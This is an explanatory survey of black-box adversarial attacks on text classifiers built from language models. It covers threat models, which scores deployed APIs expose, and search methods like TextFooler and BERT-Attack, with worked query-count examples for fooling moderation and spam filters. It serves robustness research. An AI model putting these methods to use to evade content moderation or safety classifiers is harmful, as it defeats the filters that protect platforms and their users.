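# Black-box adversarial attacks on language models used as text classifiers: what the attacker can observe and how many queries it needs

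## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and black-box access

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text it receives one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters, detectors of toxic comments, and systems that sort reviews into positive and negative. Mathematically, a classifier is a function f from texts to labels, where f(x) is the label it assigns to the text x. An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to x that makes the label wrong but would not change a human reader's judgment of the text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and to work in 2004 on the linear classifiers then used as spam filters.

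Spammers have an interest in such changes, but much of the research aims to learn how badly a classifier can fail. Random testing is a poor way to find out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but someone who looks for failures on purpose may find one much sooner.

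Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model, and they test two kinds. A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT (2018), whose developers have adjusted its weights on labelled examples of a single task. It computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. A prompted classifier is a general language model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose prompt contains the text and an instruction to label it. The model answers in words, and a program maps those words to a label. Most older papers attack fine-tuned classifiers. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) attacks prompted models, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attacks both kinds.

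### Adversarial examples

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library for attacks on language models and includes a short example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT labelled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After the attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

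The changed sentence is an adversarial example. The attack that produced it, TextFooler, is the work of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, who set two conditions for a changed text x′:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

Here Sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity that the researcher will accept. In most papers, researchers compute semantic similarity by passing both texts through a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The usual encoder is Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Formento and colleagues, who use a version of the measure based on the angle itself, require a value of at least 0.84.

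Many papers also limit the perturbation rate, the share of words that the attack changes. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) counts the positions where the words in the two texts differ, divides by the length of the text, and accepts only results below 10%. The "Spotless" sentence would fail that test, since one changed word in five is a rate of 20%.

Both numbers approximate qualities that are harder to measure. Jin and colleagues say that people should give the changed text the same label as the original, and that it should keep the original's meaning and read as natural, grammatical language. A text can pass the numerical limits without meeting these requirements, so a reported success depends partly on how strict the limits were.

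The permitted edits fall roughly into three sizes. Character edits insert, delete, swap or replace letters, so that a word looks mistyped. Word edits substitute synonyms, which the attacker may take from a thesaurus such as WordNet, from word vectors that place synonyms close together, or from a language model's predictions for a blank in the text. Sentence edits paraphrase the whole text or add a distracting sentence. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, favor word edits, arguing that defenders can easily repel character edits and that sentence edits may change the correct label. Most published attacks on classifiers substitute words.

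Methods for attacking image classifiers do not carry over directly to text. An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can compute a gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the model's error. The attacker then shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, and the picture looks the same to a person. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, and a gradient can likewise show which way to move that vector. But nearly all the points near a word's vector belong to no word, so the attacker has to jump to the vector of a real word, perhaps a distant one. Formento and colleagues observe that this jump tends to produce unnatural text with a different meaning. Some attacks on text do use gradients, such as HotFlip (2018), which *PivotAttack* (2026) lists among the standard examples. HotFlip uses the gradient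 to estimate which character swap would most increase the model's error, but it needs the model's weights.

Without gradients, the attacker must search a large space of possible edits. Jin and colleagues consider up to 50 synonyms for each word. At that limit, a 20-word review has 475,000 versions that differ from the original in exactly two places. Morris and colleagues therefore treat an attack as a combinatorial search with four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints that reject bad edits, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that queries the model and picks promising edits. Two attacks may use the same synonyms and similarity threshold and differ only in the search method, which is the part that depends most on what the attacker can observe.

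### Threat models and levels of access

A threat model describes an attacker, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For black-box attacks on text, the capabilities need splitting further into what the attacker observes, which edits are allowed and how many queries the attacker may make.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. With only two labels, the two goals are the same. Morris and colleagues reimplemented 16 published attacks, and nearly all of those on classifiers are untargeted. Real adversaries are usually more selective. A spammer, for example, gains only when the filter passes spam, not when it blocks an honest message.

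In the setting of Jin and colleagues, the attacker does not know the victim model's architecture, weights or training data. An attack that succeeds without this knowledge reveals a real weakness, but a failed attack proves little because a better-informed attacker might succeed. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that resistance to attackers with full knowledge implies resistance to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

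The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may use on one text, and it alone can determine the result of an experiment. When Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews, the attack succeeded on 13.69% of texts with a budget of 50 queries and on 73.24% with a budget of 150.

What the attacker observes is the part of the threat model on which the research literature divides most sharply. Zang and colleagues distinguish four levels:

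| Level of access | What one query returns | Other names for the level or its attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Scores and label; the attacker can also compute the gradient for any input | White-box, gradient-based |
| Scores | A probability or confidence for the labels | Soft-label, score-based, grey-box |
| Labels only | The predicted label | Hard-label, decision-based |
| No queries | Nothing, since the attacker cannot test any text in advance | Blind, no-box, hard black-box |

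Suppose replacing one word lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 60%. An attacker with score access sees the drop, keeps the edit and looks for another. An attacker with label-only access sees the same label before and after the edit, so the edit looks useless. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the central obstacle for label-only attacks, because deleting a single word hardly ever changes the label and so doesn't show which words matter.

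An attacker with no queries can change the text at random, which Zang and colleagues report works poorly, or can use a transfer attack, which is built against one model and used on another with few or no queries to the victim. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) trained a substitute classifier on other data for the same task, used its gradients to generate one altered text, and allowed themselves a single attempt against the victim.

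A deployed classifier's interface determines which level of access an attacker has. Scores and labels are harder to separate when the classifier is a prompted language model. Some interfaces return token log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote. An attacker who receives only text can still prompt the model to output its confidence, and Formento and colleagues built their attack on this stated confidence.

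### Conflicting names

These papers define "black-box" differently. Formento and colleagues reserve it for attacks that see only the final prediction, and call access to probabilities "grey-box". Guo and colleagues call both settings black-box, using "soft-label" when probabilities are visible and "hard-label" when only the prediction is. Most of the literature follows this broader use, including *SEP-Attack* (2026) and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025). The same method, TextFooler, is therefore called black-box in the paper that introduced it and grey-box in *Confidence Elicitation*.

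NIST also counts score-based and decision-based attacks as black-box, but it gives "grey-box" a different meaning, which is that the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights. Na and colleagues add the term "hard black-box" for attacks that receive no output from the victim. It is easy to confuse with "hard-label", which means that the attacker does receive a label. A reader comparing two "black-box" results has to check what each query returned.

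From here on, black-box access means that the attacker can send texts and read outputs but cannot see weights or gradients. It can be score access, where each query returns a probability or confidence for the labels, or label-only access, where each query returns only the predicted label. Under these definitions, the grey-box attacks of Formento and colleagues that rely on output probabilities are black-box attacks with score access.

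### Measuring success

Two figures summarise most experiments. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label the attack changes within its constraints. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. Clean accuracy is the victim's accuracy before any attack.

Take 500 texts, of which the victim classifies 450 correctly. The attacker skips the 50 that are already wrong and tries to change the labels of the rest, with success on 90. Then:

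- clean accuracy = 450 / 500 = 90%
- attack success rate = 90 / 450 = 20%
- accuracy under attack = (450 − 90) / 500 = 72%

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. The invented numbers are close to a real result. Formento and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a clean accuracy of 90.56% on one sentiment benchmark, an accuracy of 72.69% under their attack, and an attack success rate of 19.73%.

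Accuracy under attack can mislead when the model was inaccurate before the attack. On a news benchmark, the same model's accuracy fell to 43.06%, which looks far worse partly because its clean accuracy there was only 61.62%.

The denominator also varies between papers. Zhu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all texts in the dataset that have a wrong label after the attack. For the 500 texts above, this includes the 50 original errors as successes and gives 140 / 500, or 28%, where the usual definition gives 20%. The two agree only if the researchers discard the misclassified texts first. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ in how they define an adversarial example, with some requiring that the victim classify the original correctly and others requiring only that the label change.

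### The benchmark datasets

Five public datasets recur throughout this research. The figures for SST-2 come from Zang and colleagues, and the rounded sizes and average lengths of the other four come from Jin and colleagues.

- SST-2: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, with 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing.
- MR: short film reviews, positive or negative, with 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and an average length of 20 words.
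- AG News: titles and descriptions of news articles on world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology, with 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing, and an average length of 43 words.
- Yelp: customer reviews, negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five, with 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing, and an average length of 152 words.
- IMDB: long film reviews, positive or negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, and an average length of 215 words.

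The same limit on the perturbation rate allows more edits in a longer text. If the rate has to stay below 10%, an attacker may change one word in a 20-word MR review, four in an average AG News item and 21 in an average IMDB review.

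## What deployed classifiers return to the people who query them

Many commercial interfaces return confidence scores, though some have recently stopped, so attacks that need scores can matter outside the laboratory. Papers on label-only attacks usually assume that real interfaces return no scores. The people who receive scores are often not the people who have a reason to attack.

### Developers and end users

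Suppose a newspaper screens its readers' comments with a commercial classifier. The developer's program sends each comment to the classifier's API, which returns the probability that the comment is toxic, say 0.83. Because this exceeds the threshold of 0.7 that the developer chose, the program removes the comment. The developer can see the probability and so has score access. The reader who wrote the comment may see only that it was removed, which amounts to label-only access.

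The result a user sees depends on the threshold as well as the classifier. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks for errors in conversation logs. It scores every log with an error 0.40 and every other log 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30 the model makes no mistakes, but with the common default of 0.50 it flags nothing. Someone who saw only the flags would think the model useless, although its scores separate the two groups perfectly. Similarly, two newspapers that use the same classifier with different thresholds may treat the same comment differently.

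Some products may reveal a little more than a label. The file-storage company Box uses an OpenAI service to route business documents, and its vice president Biswaroop Palit says in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) that Box sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. If a social network did the same with posts, a delay would suggest to the person posting that the score had fallen in the middle range. But that person could not tell whether the classifier or a reviewer made the final decision, so the decision would be weaker evidence about the classifier than a label in a laboratory experiment.

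An end user can also try to open a developer account with the service behind the product. If the service runs one fixed classifier for all customers, the account gives access to the scores that the product hides. A prompted classifier is harder to copy, because its labels depend on a prompt that the product's developer wrote and outsiders normally cannot read. The same language model with a different prompt is in effect a different classifier, so using edits found on it against the product would be a transfer attack.

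### Dedicated classification services

Services built for classification commonly return scores. Google's Perspective API, which publishers and platforms use to moderate comments, returns a toxicity score for each text. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will keep it active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Amazon Comprehend and the language services of Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud have long returned confidence values along with their labels.

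OpenAI added moderation scores to its two main text interfaces, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API, on June 4, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). When a developer requests an answer from a language model, the response can now include moderation results for both the user's text and the model's answer.

In the autumn of 2026 several companies began to sell what they call decision models. The developer supplies a text, a question in ordinary words and the allowed answers, and the model returns a structured result instead of prose. Husain and Saha name TypeSafe's Jev as the first, followed by models from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. The developer sets the task much as they would for a prompted classifier, but the output resembles that of a fine-tuned classifier.

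OpenAI released its version, the Decisions API, in beta on October 6 and to all developers on October 22. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) gives the classification of inputs as a typical use. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* lists three types of answer:

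- A predicate is an estimate of the probability that a condition is true.
- A choice is one of the options that the developer defined in advance.
- A score is a rating of the input against the ordered levels of a rubric.

A predicate such as "this review is positive" gives the developer score access in the usual sense, while a choice is described as returning only a label. One request can hold up to 400 questions, so a developer who wants a number for each label can ask a yes/no question about each one. The rubric rating is between a score and a label in detail because it changes in steps, so small differences between texts may not change it.

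Other companies offer similar products. The data company Snowflake has a decision model in public preview, and its *Cortex AI Functions* recommends using the model's probabilities and confidence values to choose between automatic action and human review. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) announced Google's model on November 11 and advertised its decisions as "calibrated". Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the texts that receive 0.8 have the property in question. Even a badly calibrated score is useful to an attacker if it changes when an edit brings the text closer to the wrong label.

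A field named "probability" does not guarantee a graded score. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, relays a report by the programmer Simon Willison that Jev and OpenAI's service answer yes/no questions with exactly 1.0 or 0.0, whereas Google's model returned values such as 0.92 and 0.05 when he tried it on a video. If OpenAI's service always answered yes/no questions this way, an attacker would learn no more from the number than from a "yes" or "no".

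The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's service returns graded scores or only 0 and 1. Willison (2026), in *Release*, shows one OpenAI result, a probability of 0.0 that a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals. That question is so easy that a model with finely graded scores might well return the same value. Husain and Saha ran a larger test, using six decision models to detect errors in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing assistant. They describe every model's output as a score from 0 to 1 and tuned a separate threshold for each, including OpenAI's. Moving the threshold would have changed nothing for a model that returned only 0 and 1, so their results suggest that OpenAI's service does return intermediate values, at least on harder questions.

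### From token log probabilities to class scores

A prompted classifier outputs its label as ordinary text, so the log probability of the label's token can serve as a confidence score. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the labels it did not choose have scores too. The scores are natural logarithms, where 0 means certainty and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

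Google's own demonstration, in Dong (2025), *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the sentiment of the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The request restricts the answer to Positive, Negative or Neutral and asks for the log probabilities of the three most likely tokens. The first two columns below show Dong's sample output, and the third gives the corresponding probabilities, calculated by raising *e* to the power of each log probability.

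| Answer | Log probability | Probability | Share among the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The three probabilities add up to about 99%, and the rest belongs to other tokens. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the last column. If ℓ(y) is the log probability of label y, the calculation is

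score(y) = exp(ℓ(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the labels y′. This is the softmax function, which a fine-tuned classifier normally applies to its own raw scores. After this step the two kinds of classifier produce output of the same form, and an attack written for one can read the other.

Dong suggests two uses for such scores. A developer can accept a label only if its probability exceeds a limit such as 90%, or can have a person check the text when the two highest log probabilities are close. In the restaurant example they differ by 4.80, so the model gave "Neutral" about 120 times the probability of "Positive".

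Without the enumerated list, the model might write "neutral" in lower case or begin a full sentence, and the developer would have to add up the probabilities of many ways to give the same answer. When a label takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so a label whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Google's interface returned at most 20 alternatives for each token. A label that is not among them gets no score, although its first token cannot be more probable than the last alternative returned.

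Developers have questioned whether the returned probabilities match the model's own. In the forum thread *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a user claims that OpenAI removes certain special tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. The user also describes cases where the top token has a log probability of exactly 0, or 100%, even though the interface lists 19 other tokens with their own probabilities. OpenAI has not confirmed the claim in the thread. If the claim is right, edits that slightly reduce a very high confidence would leave the visible score unchanged, so an attacker would get less information about the texts that the model classifies most confidently.

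### Where log probabilities are still available

Google introduced log probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, in July 2025 and has since withdrawn them from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then began to fail with an error that the models did not support log probabilities. The user's code used the model as a classifier.

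Another participant in the thread said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning log probabilities too. That may have been temporary, since J_Kvt later found, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the two newer models did not. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that it was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. The reply did not address Gemini 4.

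OpenAI's support for log probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model first writes intermediate text, usually hidden from the user. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the Responses API, lists log probabilities as an optional output, but not every model supplies them. Users in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noticed that log probabilities were missing from every reasoning model since o1-preview, the company's first. One user had to remove the request for them when moving an application from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked what else could serve as a confidence score.

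Log probabilities partly returned with GPT-5.1. In early 2026, participants in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4, and all four returned the log probability of the token the model wrote. The thread's examples switch reasoning off. Requests for two or more alternative tokens worked on GPT-5.1 but caused a server error on the other three. The error was a generic message about a failed request, which looks more like a fault than a deliberate restriction. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

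In a two-label task, an attacker loses little by seeing only the probability of the model's answer. If "positive" has a probability of 0.9, "negative" must have about 0.1. With four news topics, the attacker learns how confident the model is in its answer but not which topic came second. An untargeted attack could still use that probability, but a targeted attack would lack the probabilities of the other topics.

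OpenAI's structured outputs force a model to follow a format the developer specifies, much like the enumerated list in Google's example. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence values for classification labels reported that log probabilities came back empty whenever structured outputs were on. In a small test with GPT-5.1, the same greeting produced nine log probabilities without the format and none with it. The older GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases.

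OpenAI documents the limits on log probabilities for GPT-6. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the changelog lists the lack of log probabilities among the changes developers should consider. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects requests to turn reasoning off, so it probably doesn't return log probabilities either.

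OpenAI's most capable models therefore do not return scores. This matters less for classification, since a company that labels millions of short texts has good reason to prefer a fast, cheap model. OpenAI recommends Luna for "focused, high-volume tasks", and Luna supports the setting that lets developers request log probabilities.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama 3 can compute the probability of every token, regardless of what commercial providers expose. A company that builds a classifier on such a model always has access to the scores and decides how much to show outsiders. Outsiders who know which model it is can run their own copy, but without the company's prompt or any additional training the company has done.

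### Reasons for the withdrawal

Neither Google nor OpenAI explains the change in these documents and replies. "Working as intended" shows only that Google meant to remove the feature from the 3.X models. OpenAI's changelog and GPT-6 guide only state the restriction. The closest thing to an explanation from OpenAI is an error message that a user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The message connects the restriction with reasoning but doesn't explain why reasoning should rule out log probabilities.

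Users have guessed at the companies' reasons. One participant on Google's forum thought the Gemini 3 models might be moving from preview to full release. Another, on OpenAI's forum, supposed that the company had dropped the feature because it was already altering the returned numbers to hide information. Neither user offers evidence of what the companies intended.

There is a technical reason why the numbers would mean less for a reasoning model, whether or not it influenced either company. Let x be the text, r the reasoning that the model writes about it and y the label. The model's overall probability of giving the label y is

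P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over all the chains of reasoning that the model might have written. The log probability of the final answer reflects only P(y | x, r) for the one chain that it did write. If that chain ends with the conclusion that a review is negative, the token "negative" will be almost certain, even if the model would have reached the opposite conclusion in four attempts out of ten. A developer could estimate P(y | x) by sending the same text many times and counting the labels, at the cost of many more queries.

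### Who sees only labels

The assumption behind label-only attacks holds best for end users of products that show only the outcome. Whether the product uses a private fine-tuned classifier, a moderation service or a prompted language model, only the developer's program receives the scores. Spammers and people who want to post banned comments are usually in this position. They may also be able to test far fewer texts than researchers do, because platforms can limit repeated attempts.

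Among developers, only those who call a general language model without log probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3.X models, get labels without scores. Even they can ask the model to state its confidence in words. Developers get scores if they use a moderation service, run GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, or use a decision model that returns graded probabilities. An attacker can also get scores by opening an account with the fixed classification service behind a product.

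A company testing its own classifier nearly always has more access than the outsiders it worries about. Label-only experiments help it estimate what an end user could achieve, but it has no reason to ignore the classifier's scores when it wants to find as many weaknesses as possible.

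## Attacks that use confidence scores

A confidence score helps an attacker choose among edits too numerous to try one by one. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, calculate that a text of W words with T substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has more than 10^34.

With score access, the attacker can give every version a number,

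score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where F_y(x′) is the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label y. The attack then becomes an optimization problem: make one edit, keep it if the number rises, and continue until the label changes.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, set the pattern that most later attacks follow. It first ranks the words of the text by importance. To do this it deletes each word in turn, queries the victim, and records how much the probability of the correct label falls:

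I(w_i) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_i)

If the deletion itself changes the label from y to some other label z, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of z:

I(w_i) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_i)] + [F_z(x without w_i) − F_z(x)]

With two labels, the extra term never changes the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label already causes a larger fall than one that does not. The term can change the ranking when there are more labels. Suppose a classifier gives the correct topic of a news item a probability of 0.90. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.40 and raises another topic from 0.04 to 0.45, which changes the label. Deleting a different word lowers the correct topic to 0.35, but no other topic overtakes it, so the label stays the same. The second word causes the larger fall, 0.55 against 0.50, but the extra term adds 0.41 to the first word's score and ranks it higher, at 0.91.

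After the ranking, TextFooler drops stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. By then it has used a query on each of them. It takes the remaining words in order of importance and looks for up to 50 synonyms for each, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two words' vectors. It discards synonyms that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the sentence too much, and queries the victim with the rest.

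If any of these synonyms changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, if any does, and moves on to the next word. It does not return to a word it has already changed.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive with a probability of 0.93. Ranking the sentence's nine words takes nine queries, one per deletion. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.62, an importance of 0.31. Deleting "acting" lowers it to 0.91, an importance of 0.02, and the other seven words matter even less.

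| Queries | Text sent to the victim | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original sentence | 0.93 |
| 2–10 | The sentence with one word deleted | 0.62 without "superb", 0.91 without "acting" |
| 11 | "superb" replaced with "fine" | 0.71 |
| 12 | "acting" also replaced with "playing" | 0.46 |

The label is now negative, after 12 queries. An attacker with label-only access would have seen "positive" 11 times in a row. (Whether "fine" means the same as "superb" is a separate question.)

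The example allows only one candidate for each word. If five synonyms of each word had passed the filters, the attack would have needed 1 + 9 + 5 + 5 = 20 queries. In general, the count is

queries = 1 + n + Σ c_i,

where n is the number of words in the text and c_i is the number of candidates that the attack tries for word i. The sum covers only the words it reaches before the label changes.

Guo and colleagues give average query counts for TextFooler on four benchmarks. The last column below shows what remains of each average after subtracting the ranking queries and the query for the original text.

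| Dataset | Average words | Average queries | Queries per word | Left for candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 110 | 5.5 | 89 |
| AG News | 43 | 255 | 5.9 | 211 |
| Yelp | 152 | 406 | 2.7 | 253 |
| IMDB | 215 | 733 | 3.4 | 517 |

Trying 50 candidates for every word of an average IMDB review would take more than 10,000 queries. The real average is far lower because the filters reject many candidates and the attack usually stops long before the end of its list.

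These averages depend on the victim model and on the attack's filters. On IMDB, Jin and colleagues needed 1,134 queries against BERT but only 524 against an older convolutional network. Removing the check on sentence meaning lowered the BERT figure to 884, even though more candidates then qualified for a query. The synonyms that the check had rejected were often the most effective ones, so the attack finished sooner without it.

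### Other candidates and rankings

Deletion is an imperfect test of importance. In the invented example, deleting "acting" cost only 0.02, but replacing it with "playing" later cost 0.25. PWWS, an attack by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, tests the replacements themselves before it decides on an order. It takes synonyms from WordNet, adds substitutes for names of people and places, and finds the candidate for each word that lowers the correct label's probability most. If ΔP_i is that fall and S_i is the fall when a placeholder for an unknown word replaces word i, PWWS ranks the words by

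H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i.

Two words whose values of S differ by 0.3 get weights that differ by a factor of only 1.35, so ΔP often decides the order. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS reduced accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% and changed 3.81% of the words. When the attack used the same synonyms but ordered the words by S alone, accuracy fell to 9.64% and the attack changed 14.38% of the words. But to set this order, PWWS has to query every candidate for every word before it makes its first replacement.

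*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. It then gets candidate replacements for each position from a separate copy of BERT. The input to this copy keeps the original word, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT might propose "dog", which fits the sentence equally well but changes its meaning. BERT also tends to propose antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes them with a dictionary. The attacker runs this copy of BERT on their own computer, so generating candidates requires no queries to the victim. Ranking still takes one query per word, and testing takes one query per candidate.

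In a comparison on Yelp, BERT-Attack needed an average of 273 queries, while TextFooler needed 743. BERT-Attack reduced the victim model's accuracy to 5.1%, compared with 6.6% for TextFooler, and changed 4.1% of the words instead of 12.8%. It seems to need fewer replacements, and so fewer queries, because its candidate words suit the context.

Other researchers have tried to rank words with fewer queries. An attacker can delete each half of the text in turn, keep the half whose removal lowers the victim's confidence more, and split that half again until one word remains. For a 256-word text, this finds a word in 16 queries instead of 256. But it can miss an important word in the half it discards, and it has to search again for each further word. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, found that halving used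 more queries than word-by-word ranking on IMDB reviews (484 against 425) when the victim was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

Their own sentence-based method first finds the most important sentence and narrows the search within it, testing single words once the remaining segment is short. It took 362 queries, 15% fewer than word-by-word ranking, with almost the same success rate. Against Llama 3, versions of the method took between 436 and 459 queries, more than the 430 that word-by-word ranking took.

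An attacker can also train a substitute model on the returned scores and use it to plan the attack. *SEP-Attack* gives the method BBA as an example.

### Other search methods

TextFooler ranks the words once and then works down the list. A full greedy search instead tries every candidate at every position, makes the best replacement, and starts again with the new text. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step.

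Two other methods keep a population of altered texts. A genetic algorithm combines the more successful texts and makes random changes to the results. Particle swarm optimization moves each text toward the best version of it found so far and toward the best text in the population. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) combined particle swarm optimization with candidate words from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning.

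New attacks often change both the candidates and the search method, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods using the same candidates and filters for each. The results below are for BERT, with synonyms from word vectors. The averages count only successful attacks. In the second column, b is the number of texts that beam search keeps, p is the population size and g is the number of rounds.

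| Search method | Queries grow with | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | W × T | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

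On short reviews, full greedy search needs only slightly more queries than ranking and succeeds more often. On the longer Yelp reviews, ranking needs by far the fewest queries of these methods, while the particle swarm needs about 107 times as many to raise the success rate by 13.5 percentage points. The choice of candidate substitutes affected the success rate more than the search method did. With HowNet substitutes and looser filters, ranking by deletion succeeded on 91.9% of Yelp reviews.

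The success rates in the table are much lower than those Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler, mainly because Yoo and colleagues set strict similarity thresholds of 0.9.

The two groups also reached different conclusions about how much the ranking helps. When Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same, BERT's accuracy on MR after the attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. Yoo and colleagues found almost no difference on MR in the setting shown in the table, with 17.6% success in random order and 17.0% with ranking. This is partly because they let the search continue until it had tried every word, so a random order could still reach the important words later. The random order required more edits, changing 8.2% of the words on Yelp compared with 6.9% for the ranked order.

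The random order used fewer queries (61 versus 189 on Yelp) because it skipped the ranking. But Yoo and colleagues found that ranking produced more successful attacks at all but the smallest query budgets.

Ranking words by confidence scores worked as well as or better than ranking them by the victim model's gradients in 12 of 15 comparisons. An attacker who sees only the scores can therefore choose which words to attack about as well as one with full access to the model, but needs more queries.

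### When greedy search is nearly optimal

A greedy search takes the best edit at each step, so it can miss two edits that work only in combination. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. However, greedy search has a guarantee if the problem has a property called submodularity.

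Let f(S) be the highest score for the target label that the attacker can reach by changing only the words at the positions in the set S. The function f is submodular if

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

for every set A contained in a larger set B and every position i outside B. In other words, an edit helps at least as much when the attacker has made few other edits as when the attacker has made many. Under this condition, a greedy search that may change m words achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with m words.

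The guaranteed rise can still be too small for the attack to succeed. Suppose the wrong label starts at 0.07 and the best set of edits would raise it by 0.60, to 0.67. The guaranteed rise is only 0.38, to 0.45, which does not change the label. The guarantee also assumes that the search compares all remaining positions at every step, as full greedy search does. TextFooler fixes its order in advance, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

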